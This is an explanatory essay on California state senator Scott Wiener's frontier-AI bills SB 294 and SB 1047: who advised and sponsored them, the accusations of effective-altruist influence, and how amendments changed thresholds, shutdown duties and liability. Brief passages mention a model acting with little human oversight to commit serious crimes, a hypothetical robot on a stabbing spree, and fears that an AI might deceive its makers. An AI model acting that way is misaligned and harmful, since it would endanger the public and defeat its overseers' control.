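This history explains why Wiener wanted to act early, but not why he focused on catastrophes. Social media and data collection do everyday harm to millions of users, and his bills leave out the closest equivalents in AI, such as biased decisions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an Assembly member from across the bay, addressed bias in the same session with a bill on software that makes decisions about people. Wiener targeted weapons and cyberattacks, presumably because the people he was meeting feared them most.

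Another weakness of the comparison is that lawmakers who regret acting slowly on social media can point to the damage it did, while nobody could point to an AI catastrophe. Wiener answers that waiting for one would repeat the mistake. That is a sound reason to look for a danger early, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

### SB 294, item by item

Wiener announced SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 13, 2023, one day before the legislature finished for the year. It was an intent bill of less than three pages and never advanced past the Senate Rules Committee. His office described its contents in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

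The rules would apply to developers of frontier models, with computing power as the test, as in the later bills. The outline set no computing threshold and, as the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294*, didn't define "frontier".

Each company would have to explain in its testing plan which dangers it was testing its models for, how it planned to improve those tests, what it would do if it saw a warning sign, and when it would consider it dangerous to give a model new and unpredictable abilities. This last requirement comes close to making a company state in advance when it would stop. The plans would have to cover unintended consequences as well as deliberate misuse, and also the company's larger future models.

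Companies would submit the plans to a reviewing body, which would assess them and carry out audits where it saw a need. Wiener didn't say whether this would be a new agency or an existing one. He admitted to TIME that no California agency could do the job "tomorrow", and said Governor Newsom would ultimately decide which body to use.

A company that failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable for resulting threats to public safety, whether they came from misuse or accidents. Wiener told TIME that he didn't want to prejudge whether the company or individual staff members would be responsible, and that he cared mainly about giving labs a real incentive to be careful.

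Developers would have to protect their most advanced systems from foreign governments. Otherwise, someone could steal a finished model and ignore every precaution its developer had agreed to.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to verify who their customers were whenever they offered enough of it to train a frontier model. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules to catch money laundering. The requirement suits a law based on computing power because few organizations own enough chips to train a frontier model. A developer who wanted to avoid the state's attention would probably have to rent them, and the cloud company would know who it was.

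The 2023 proposal already included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that relied on the state's universities and community colleges. Both later bills kept it. Wiener's office said the plan built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud, but Alexander credits the idea to Economic Security Project Action, one of the later sponsors. If Alexander is right, the group's ideas had reached Wiener before the time when, by Calvin's account, Wiener was looking for partners.

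The outline also had broader economic aims that the press release mostly left out. According to *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (Werner, 2023), the outline stated an intention to soften the effects of AI on workers who lose their jobs and to share the economic gains, but it didn't propose a way to do either.

Wiener later described SB 294 as largely consistent with SB 1047, and the main ideas do match. But the SB 294 outline left out the decisions most likely to be disputed: how large a model had to be for the rules to apply, who would enforce them and who would pay if something went wrong.

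### Who advised him, and who answered

Of the three outsiders the press release quoted in support, Paul Christiano was the only one whose organization Wiener's office said it had consulted. Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. He said California could remove most of the risk and keep nearly all the benefit if labs had clear policies for spotting early warning signs of dangerous abilities and reacting to them. Such policies closely resemble the testing plans in SB 294, so his group probably influenced the central part of the bill.

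Katja Grace was the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies where AI is heading. She argued that regulation usually comes after a new technology has done harm, and that with advanced AI this would be "unacceptably dangerous." She expected many harms across many parts of life at once, and she thought AI development could soon accelerate itself. If so, lawmakers would have less time to catch up than they had with social media. This considerably strengthens Wiener's argument, but only for readers who share her forecast.

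Wiener's office quoted a tweet by Roy Bahat, who ran the venture capital fund Bloomberg Beta. Nothing in the release suggests that he had worked on the bill. Bahat was pleased that both the legislature and the governor were taking AI regulation seriously, and he wanted more public money for research along with "appropriate limits," though he endorsed no particular rule. He was the only investor of the three, which made his support useful evidence that the idea appealed to more than just people who studied catastrophes.

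Wiener says he texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists, senior people at technology companies and others, including some he expected to dislike it, and offered to meet them. Hardly anyone replied. He told Frazier and colleagues that "you could hear a pin drop", and he attributed the silence to people being busy running companies and making investments.

He was answering an accusation of secrecy when he said this, and the texts aren't public. TIME's coverage of the outline the day he released it does confirm the publication. He also told Albergotti that he made "quite a few changes" before introducing SB 1047 because of feedback from people in AI, including some who wanted faster development. The two statements are compatible if most of that feedback came later. Before introducing the full bill, he sent a draft to another set of people, several of whom eventually opposed it. He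 said some of them didn't respond and others told him it looked reasonable.

Wiener could infer very little from the silence in the fall of 2023 about whether the industry would accept a law. An investor who opened the link would have found no penalty and no threshold to compare with the models her companies were building, so she had no particular reason to object until he filled in the details.

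## Who helped write SB 1047, and did effective altruists steer him?

Wiener filled in those details with the help of three outside organizations, which became the bill's sponsors. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had close ties to effective altruism. Critics of SB 1047 came to believe that effective altruists had steered Wiener into the subject and then written his bill. Effective altruists did help write it, and people in their circles probably helped interest him in AI risk. The most detailed version of the charge is that they reached him through housing, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

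### The three sponsors

The Action Fund brought technical knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, founded its parent, the Center for AI Safety, which does technical research and is known for a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Tax rules limit how much lobbying a charity like the center can do, so it set up the fund to work on policy directly. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that the center did this partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept coming to it with questions. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks played a big role in drafting the bill.

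Encode Justice brought young people to the campaign for SB 1047. Sneha Revanur, who is from San José, founded the group in 2020 when she was 15, according to KQED. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* records her testimony on the bill in April and June 2024. Late in the campaign, the group recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A critic whom Scott Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten said that some of these actors supported the bill even though they dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe.

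Economic Security California Action cared mostly about who gets to use AI. Its director, Teri Olle, argued that a handful of companies dominate the market because few others can afford the computing power, so people with good ideas in medicine or science never get to try them. Her group's answer was CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The group's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) put the cluster in its headline and treated safety testing as the bill's other half. Alexander, who supported SB 1047 and whose readers include many effective altruists, joked that this group "isn't part of our conspiracy." He assumed someone had made a deal to combine two wish lists in one bill.

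Wiener had already published an outline of the bill, SB 294, when he approached the sponsors, and Calvin told Rodriguez that the sponsors' job was to put "technical meat on the bones." Calvin said that some legislators leave the substance of a bill to staff and outsiders, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to understand and agree with each approach. On The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin worked for a sponsor and wanted the bill to pass, so he had an obvious reason to present Wiener as the one in charge.

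### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball thought the Action Fund had done far more than advise. He was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, and he opposed the bill, partly because he distrusted the idea of a central AI regulator. Shortly before the Assembly voted, he asked in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* why a politician who hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress would alienate the technology industry.

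Part of his answer was that California's legislators think of themselves as the country's technology regulators. Wiener would probably agree, since he has often said that California must act because Congress won't.

The rest of Ball's answer was about effective altruism, starting with housing. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with the movement, funded YIMBY groups early on. By Ball's count, it had given them around $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored Wiener's SB 10. Wiener had championed the YIMBY cause since at least 2018. Ball concluded that Wiener and effective altruists had been in touch for years before SB 294.

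Open Philanthropy had also given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety. When Wiener wanted to regulate AI, he turned to the center, which, in Ball's view, drafted the bill "in all but name." Given this long relationship, Ball was not surprised that Wiener shared effective altruists' position on AI.

### Checking the money

Ball's sums are too low. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, publishes its grants. So does Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also helped found Open Philanthropy. The two largest grants appear in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*.

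| Recipient | Date | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| California YIMBY | April 2018 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| California YIMBY | August 2018 | $350,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| California YIMBY | April 2019 | $2,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| California YIMBY | June 2021 | $2,600,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| California YIMBY | 2022 | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| California YIMBY | 2023 | $3,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
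| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Open Philanthropy |

California YIMBY received $8.65 million in all. About $5.45 million of that came by June 2021, before Newsom signed SB 10. That is nearly eleven times the $500,000 Ball reported, which matches only the first grant. The Center for AI Safety received about $12.5 million. The two organizations therefore depended on the same funder even more than Ball thought.

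Open Philanthropy made its last grant to the center in October 2023, one month after Wiener published SB 294 and four months before he introduced SB 1047. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. The money would have helped to run the center through most of the fight over the bill, but the center had less reason to please a funder that was ending its support.

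### What a shared funder shows

A shared funder makes it more likely that people in two organizations know each other, but it is much weaker evidence that a politician who works with one organization will adopt the other's views.

Open Philanthropy funded housing work through a land-use program separate from its AI program. When it made its first grant to California YIMBY, it estimated that each new home on the California coast was worth a few hundred thousand dollars to society, so even a small increase in the odds of building more would justify the expense.

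Other donors to the same group wanted different things from AI law. Grantable's *California YIMBY*, a summary of tax filings, lists about $1.5 million between 2020 and 2022 from the advocacy arm of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropy. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, opposed SB 1047. Technology companies and executives had also funded both the YIMBY movement and Wiener's own campaigns. If housing money predicted a politician's position on AI, it would have been at least as reasonable to expect Wiener to side with the industry.

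The dates don't support Ball's argument much either. Wiener was meeting YIMBY leaders when he was still a city supervisor, and he had passed SB 35 and introduced SB 827 before California YIMBY got its first grant from Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy had already funded the advocates who started California YIMBY, and its *Sightline Institute — YIMBYtown (2022)* notes that it supported the first three national YIMBY conferences, beginning in 2016. Wiener could easily have met people from Open Philanthropy in those years.

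But Ball doesn't identify anyone who introduced Wiener to AI risk through housing, or any housing donor or activist who asked him to take it up. His evidence is the funding and the years of joint work on housing, and he infers the rest. Wiener has consistently told a different story. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a September 2025 interview, he said the issue came to him "organically" from startup founders and technologists in San Francisco. No guest list is public, so someone he knew from housing may have invited him to one of those dinners, but nobody has shown that this happened.

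Similar accusations continued after SB 1047. In October 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, alleged that some AI safety advocates were acting in their own interest or that of billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that the safety groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety were public.

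### Who approached whom, and who wrote what

The order of events also matters, because a group that brings a legislator a finished bill has more influence than one he asks for help with his own bill.

Pirate Wires (2024), the website that also published Ball's essay, investigated the center's role in July 2024. It reported that Wiener first contacted the center about regulating AI, the center created the Action Fund, and he then asked the fund to be a sponsor. The editors added the fund's creation to this account after Calvin told them that it happened after Wiener had "approached us about being a co-sponsor." Both Pirate Wires and Calvin say that Wiener made the approach. This agreement between a hostile publication and a sponsor helps Wiener, although most of Pirate Wires' information about the approach came from Calvin.

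Neither of them gives a date for the first contact. If Wiener called the center before September 2023, the center could have influenced SB 294 too. It is certain only that the outline had the bill's main ideas before the sponsors began work on the full text.

Ball's evidence does not fully support his phrase "in all but name." He and Pirate Wires relied on Calvin's interviews, a detailed thread in which Hendrycks explained and defended the bill's provisions, and Hendrycks's testimony to a legislative committee on July 2. These sources are good evidence that Hendrycks knew the bill in detail and had worked on it. But neither Ball nor Pirate Wires produced drafts or emails showing who wrote which clause, or whether Wiener rejected anything the sponsors wanted.

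Some of Ball's reporting suggests that the center didn't get everything it wanted. He wrote that earlier in 2024 it had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs. The threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher. Calvin told Rodriguez that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as developer licenses, government testing, or strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. SB 1047 had none of these. Wiener may have overruled his sponsors, or they may have asked only for what they thought could pass.

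Sponsors often do much of the drafting in Sacramento, as Brian Hanlon had for one of Wiener's housing bills, so it would also be odd to treat this as a sign of something improper. People can reasonably object to laws being made this way, but the objection applies to much of what the legislature does.

When Wiener returned with SB 53, the Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the sponsors as Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. So his interest in the subject didn't depend on Hendrycks's organization, though he still had help from people who worry about the same dangers.

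### A better case for influence

Ball also briefly made a stronger case for the influence of effective altruists, one that doesn't rely on housing. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he wrote, legislators felt they had to do something about AI, and almost all the groups ready to advise them came from effective altruism or took money from it. The U.S. Senate then held forums with more than 150 people, including executives, academics and union representatives. Ball thought these calmed Congress down, and he complained that Sacramento did nothing similar.

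This fits much better with how Wiener came to the subject, through the salons and perhaps the briefing from Alexander's ex-girlfriend. He then chose the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce the risks of AI, as a sponsor, so he probably wasn't looking to be told that the danger was exaggerated.

Effective altruists influenced Wiener the way most advocates hope to influence a politician, by making an argument he found convincing. None of this means that they controlled him, and he didn't simply repeat their views. Ball associated the movement with fears that an AI might deceive its makers or rapidly improve itself, while Wiener mostly talked about weapons and cyberattacks, though he may have chosen that emphasis to persuade voters. When Frazier and colleagues asked him about the AI safety movement on *Scaling Laws*, he said that most people fall somewhere between effective altruists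 and "accelerationists," who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

The bill had supporters outside effective altruism, though Ball's starting question also assumed it had almost none. In the spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill's supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations," and by August they included SEIU, one of the country's largest unions. Wiener could have concluded from this that the bill had a constituency, without any secret allegiance to effective altruism.

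### Hendrycks's startup

The most concrete accusation concerned Hendrycks's financial interests. On July 16, 2024, two weeks after he testified for SB 1047, Gray Swan announced its launch and listed him as a co-founder. The company sold tools for making AI models safer and testing their security. SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to hire outside auditors. On July 19, Brandon Gorrell argued in Pirate Wires that Hendrycks could profit from a market his own bill would create, and that his company could end up setting the standards for everyone else.

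Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would work more like accountants, checking whether a company had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and described himself as only an advisor. Gorrell pointed out that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor." Gorrell also argued that auditors would need test results to look at, and that Gray Swan's product Shade could produce them.

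Gorrell had a point, because Gray Swan could have benefited without becoming an auditor. A law that makes companies prove their models are safe tends to help anyone who sells safety tests. It is less clear how much Gray Swan would have gained, since the bill covered only a few very large developers and the company said it was building products for developers of every size.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet its audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid advisor. He made this commitment a month before the Assembly's floor vote, but only after the Senate had passed the bill and reporters had raised the issue. He would have done better to disclose the company and leave it before he testified.

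Nobody has shown that the stake affected any provision of the bill, and greed does not explain Hendrycks's behavior very well. Goldman reported that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, paid him $1 a year for advice, that the data company Scale AI later paid him $12, and that neither gave him equity. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity over the controversy, then corrected himself on Astral Codex Ten. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down. There is no sign that Wiener had any financial interest in Gray Swan.

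### The charge of secrecy

Critics also accused Wiener of writing the bill behind closed doors with people from one side. When Frazier and colleagues asked him about this in October 2025, he dismissed much of it as "conspiracy-brain." He pointed to his texts about SB 294 and the drafts of SB 1047 he had sent out. He won't say who received the drafts, so nobody else can check his claim about them.

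Wiener's office and the Senate's public analysis both named the bill's sponsors. While the bill was moving through the legislature, his office also contacted Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, and told him there would be many chances to amend it. Labenz responded by having Calvin and Ball on the program together to look for changes they could both accept.

Wiener's reply is convincing on secrecy but doesn't fully answer the complaint that he listened to one side. An investor he texted could send comments if she found the time, while the Action Fund was helping to write the bill. Wiener says hardly anyone outside the sponsors' circle paid attention to SB 1047 until about three months after he introduced it, when a few large accelerationist accounts attacked it on Twitter. He then made major amendments on open-source models and the shutdown requirement. Those amendments are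 public, unlike his text messages, and are the best evidence that people who had no part in the first draft could still change the bill.

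## What did SB 1047 require, and how did he change it during 2024?

The first version of SB 1047 required developers to judge, before training a frontier model, whether it would be dangerous. Amendments removed that requirement in June 2024, and in August Wiener dropped the proposed state agency that would have overseen the industry. The duties to write a safety framework and test the largest models stayed in the bill through every round of amendments.

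### The February version

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models likely to perform about as well on standard tests, so a developer couldn't avoid the law just by training more efficiently. This version had no dollar threshold, and the $100 million in Wiener's announcement was only an estimate.

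The central idea was the "positive safety determination." Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant the ability to help cause a catastrophe that would be much harder to cause without such a model. The ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

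A developer could make the determination by comparing its planned model with one already known to be safe, if the planned model would score lower on every relevant test. The developer would then send its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that couldn't rule out danger could still train the model if it first took precautions. It had to secure the model against skilled hackers, be able to shut it down, and follow official guidance and industry best practices. It also had to write a safety framework (the bill's "safety and security protocol") setting out its tests and the results that would count as safe. After training, it had to run the tests and could try again to rule out danger. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

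A new office in the state's Department of Technology, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual reports, write safety standards and accredit auditors. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an AI emergency. Developers' fees would pay for the office.

SB 1047 required cloud companies to check any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, as Wiener's 2023 outline had proposed. They had to record the customer's identity, payment method and internet addresses, and keep the records for seven years. The bill also required cloud companies and model developers to publish their prices and treat customers evenly. Economic Security California Action wanted the pricing rule to help startups compete.

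The February text gave the attorney general little discretion in enforcing these requirements, because it said the attorney general "shall" sue anyone reasonably suspected of a violation. Penalties ran up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could order the company to delete the model after a harm occurred or when a threat was imminent.

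### The catch-22

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they couldn't train a model until they knew it was safe, and couldn't know that without testing it. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee responded that the coalition had misread the bill. The committee said a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that a model was safe, and if it couldn't, it could still train the model with precautions. The committee expected most developers to do this.

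The committee was right about the text, but its answer made the determination look rather pointless. If hardly any developers could honestly rule out danger before training, the determination mainly excused a few of them based on a prediction.

Wiener first tried to soften the bill. A March amendment protected developers that made an honest mistake, if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied. By early June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption," and developers needed only "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

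The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption. It agreed with the Chamber that developers couldn't sensibly assess a model before it existed, but it also thought that if models above the threshold were risky enough to regulate, exempting some of them made little sense. As a result, every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety framework and assess the model's risks.

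### The $100 million threshold

On May 20, the day before the Senate's vote, Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the bill could burden startups and academics. He said he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. By June 5 he had limited the definition to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. He had also removed the clause about models with similar performance.

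This answered two criticisms. Startups had worried that falling chip prices would eventually bring them over a threshold meant for the largest companies, and the cost test prevented that. The performance clause had also been hard to apply, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had asked who would decide which tests counted.

The drawback of this certainty was that a dangerous model could fall outside the law simply because computing got cheaper. The privacy committee noticed the problem but fixed only part of it. Its amendments let the state change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

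### Shutting down a model that anyone can download

Developers of open-source models had a different problem because they can't get copies of a model back after releasing it. They publish the model's weights, its internal numbers, and anyone can then download, run and modify it.

The February bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all copies of it on any computer in the possession of "a person," without specifying which person. Read broadly, this meant a developer had to be able to switch off copies on strangers' computers, which would have made an open release impossible. Wiener wrote in his May letter that he had never intended this and that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

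His early June amendment exempted models released under a license that the developer does not grant at its own discretion. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that the change responded to supporters of open models, who feared that only closed models could comply. The Chamber reasonably complained that the wording was hard to interpret. The privacy committee replaced the exemption with a simpler rule that covered modified models and other copies only if the developer controlled them. A developer could comply by being able to turn off its own hardware, without building a switch into the model. The final text applied the same limit to the original model.

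The privacy committee also tightened the bill. It replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk with a clear prohibition. It closed a loophole that might have let a company escape most of its duties by copying its own model onto another machine. It also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, after which developers would need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor to release a covered model.

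### Who answers for a modified model?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for instance to make it better at medical questions. It can also remove safeguards, so the bill had to define when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

In the June 5 version, that happened once someone had fine-tuned the model using more than 25 percent of the computing that went into the original. The privacy committee replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A fixed number is easier to apply because a company fine-tuning someone else's model may not know how much computing the original took.

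The committee doubted that either threshold was set at the right level. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or chunks of text. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore change a model substantially while staying far below the fine-tuning threshold, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result.

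In August Wiener added a condition that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so the condition would have changed little at first. Once computing became three times cheaper, the condition would have started to keep smaller companies from being treated as frontier developers.

The amendment also seems to have introduced a mistake. The $10 million figure appears in the definition of the modified copies for which the original developer stays responsible. Read literally, that definition excludes any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although the committee had been worried about cheap fine-tuning. Wiener probably didn't mean to exclude those copies, because the final bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

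### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic had less reason to worry about copies, because it keeps its models' weights private. It mainly objected that the state would tell companies how to prevent catastrophes before anyone knew what worked. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) said it had spent months writing its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. It thought the Frontier Model Division, which had no experience building such models, was likely to get the details wrong.

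The company wanted to replace most enforcement before a disaster with liability after one. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and be honest about it, but could choose its contents. If a weak framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would be partly liable, even if a criminal had misused its model.

Wiener adopted much of this in his amendments of August 15. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), compares with Anthropic's main requests as follows:

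| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to dishonesty, missing frameworks and imminent danger | Partly: penalties need harm or an imminent threat, but court orders don't |
| Consider the quality of the framework when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
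| Publish a redacted safety framework | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop the rules on pricing | Yes |
| Set the fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees as whistleblowers | No, contractors and unpaid advisors too |
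| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

In an August 21 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the drawbacks but said it wasn't certain.

The perjury penalty was an easy concession for Wiener because it added little to the bill and was attracting a lot of attention. Some critics had claimed that the bill threatened developers with prison. Wiener had replied in May, correctly, that perjury means deliberately lying to the government and that nobody gets convicted of it for an honest mistake. In the final text, a senior officer instead signs an ordinary statement of compliance for the attorney general.

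The change to "reasonable care" was more substantial. The June text required a developer's framework to give reasonable assurance that the model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk. The new standard applied to the developer's conduct rather than the result. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation and notes that it is the most common standard in injury law. Under it, a developer that had worked hard to prevent a disaster and failed would have had a better defense.

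Anthropic and open-source developers both asked Wiener to loosen the bill, but they disagreed about whether developers should be responsible when other people misused their models. Open-source developers did not want that responsibility. Anthropic wanted companies to share responsibility for misuse because it thought developers could train their models to resist it. Wiener changed the bill so that open-source developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but they would still have to take care before release.

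### Did negligence law already cover this?

In the May letter, Wiener called his approach "light touch." He said he had rejected three stronger ideas from prominent figures in AI: licensing, strict liability and a right for any member of the public to sue.

Wiener's main legal argument was that developers already faced broader liability than anything in his bill. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, with no exception for AI. Anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, whatever the size of the model or the harm. Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could sue, and only over the largest models. Wiener expected the attorney general to use this power sparingly because the office has limited resources. The final version said the attorney general "may" sue, which made clear that the office could choose not to, as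 the February text had not clearly done.

This responds well to the claim that SB 1047 invented liability for AI, but less well to the complaint that the bill increased it. The final text stated that its duties were in addition to existing law, so developers would have faced enforcement by the attorney general as well as the private lawsuits Wiener described.

Existing law is also least clear about the cases Wiener cared about most, in which a criminal uses someone else's model. He conceded that this area of law was "new and unsettled." Anthropic pointed out that courts would not blame a laptop's maker if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack. The company wanted AI treated differently and described its version of the bill as "strengthening and clarifying" the law of negligence. If Anthropic was right, SB 1047 would have made some cases easier to win, which was presumably one of the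 bill's aims.

The bill also created duties that applied before anyone got hurt, whereas an ordinary negligence suit requires an injury. A company could face legal action for skipping an audit or writing an inadequate safety framework.

These additions would have burdened developers of open models most. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or repair a safeguard after release. An open-source developer can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, so it has to get its safeguards right before release. Auditors would have checked whether it had taken reasonable care, and a published report of its failings could have helped anyone who later sued. It also couldn't have relied on the liability disclaimer that open-source licenses usually contain, because the final bill voided contract terms that waived liability for violations or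 shifted it to users.

A cautious lawyer could reasonably have advised such a company to keep its next model closed. Wiener replied, correctly, that almost no open-source developer would have had any duties, since few can spend $100 million on training. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because small developers often build on models that large companies give away, and they would lose out if those companies stopped.

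Wiener had a stronger argument when he said that the burden depended on the danger. Developers had little to fear from releasing a model if tests showed that it couldn't help cause a catastrophe. If it could, they had good reason to take more care, because they couldn't recall it after release. He promised to protect open-source releases only "in the vast majority of cases," and a bill that made no difference to the riskiest releases would have failed at its main purpose. Models with inconclusive test results were harder cases. The bill would probably have discouraged the release of some harmless ones, though nobody could say how many.

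### The final text

The bill that reached Newsom in September required the safety framework to describe the developer's protections and tests, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and how it would deal with later modifications. The framework had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to review the framework every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the attorney general on request.

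Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records of the tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From January 2026, two years earlier than the privacy committee had proposed, the developer would need an independent audit every year, but it would no longer need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

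Critical harm meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
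- other harms of comparable severity.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted to remove the $500 million minimum because developers would struggle to estimate damage so precisely in a test, but Wiener kept it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier version excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The privacy committee objected that this might excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people about as easily without it.

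The maximum penalties were still 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but the percentages now applied only to the cost of the computing used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, with no fixed limit.

Wiener also changed when each remedy applied. The February version let a court order a company to stop only if there was harm or an imminent threat, but set no such condition on penalties. In the final text, penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation. Anthropic thought these powers were much narrower than the earlier ones but still worried that the state could overreach.

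The plan for CalCompute became less definite. The February bill required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster. The final version required a consortium to design a framework for it by January 2026, but only if the legislature provided the money.

Whistleblower protections grew the most. In February they covered employees who told the attorney general that their company was breaking the bill's safety rules. By August they also covered contractors, unpaid safety advisors and corporate officers, and whistleblowers could also go to the state's labor commissioner. They could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Developers also had to set up an anonymous channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

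## How did San Francisco's AI workers, founders and investors respond to SB 1047?

San Francisco's AI industry split over SB 1047, sometimes within a single company. Most prominent investors opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs asked Newsom to sign it, and a few startups also supported it. Most voters liked the bill when pollsters described it fairly, though many had probably not heard of it before.

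### A quiet spring

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had expected SB 1047 to be a typical technology bill, with some opposition and some negotiation before it either passed or failed. For about three months, founders, investors and researchers hardly discussed it, although the Chamber of Commerce's coalition was already attacking it in committee in April. They began discussing it that spring, when accelerationists attacked it on Twitter.

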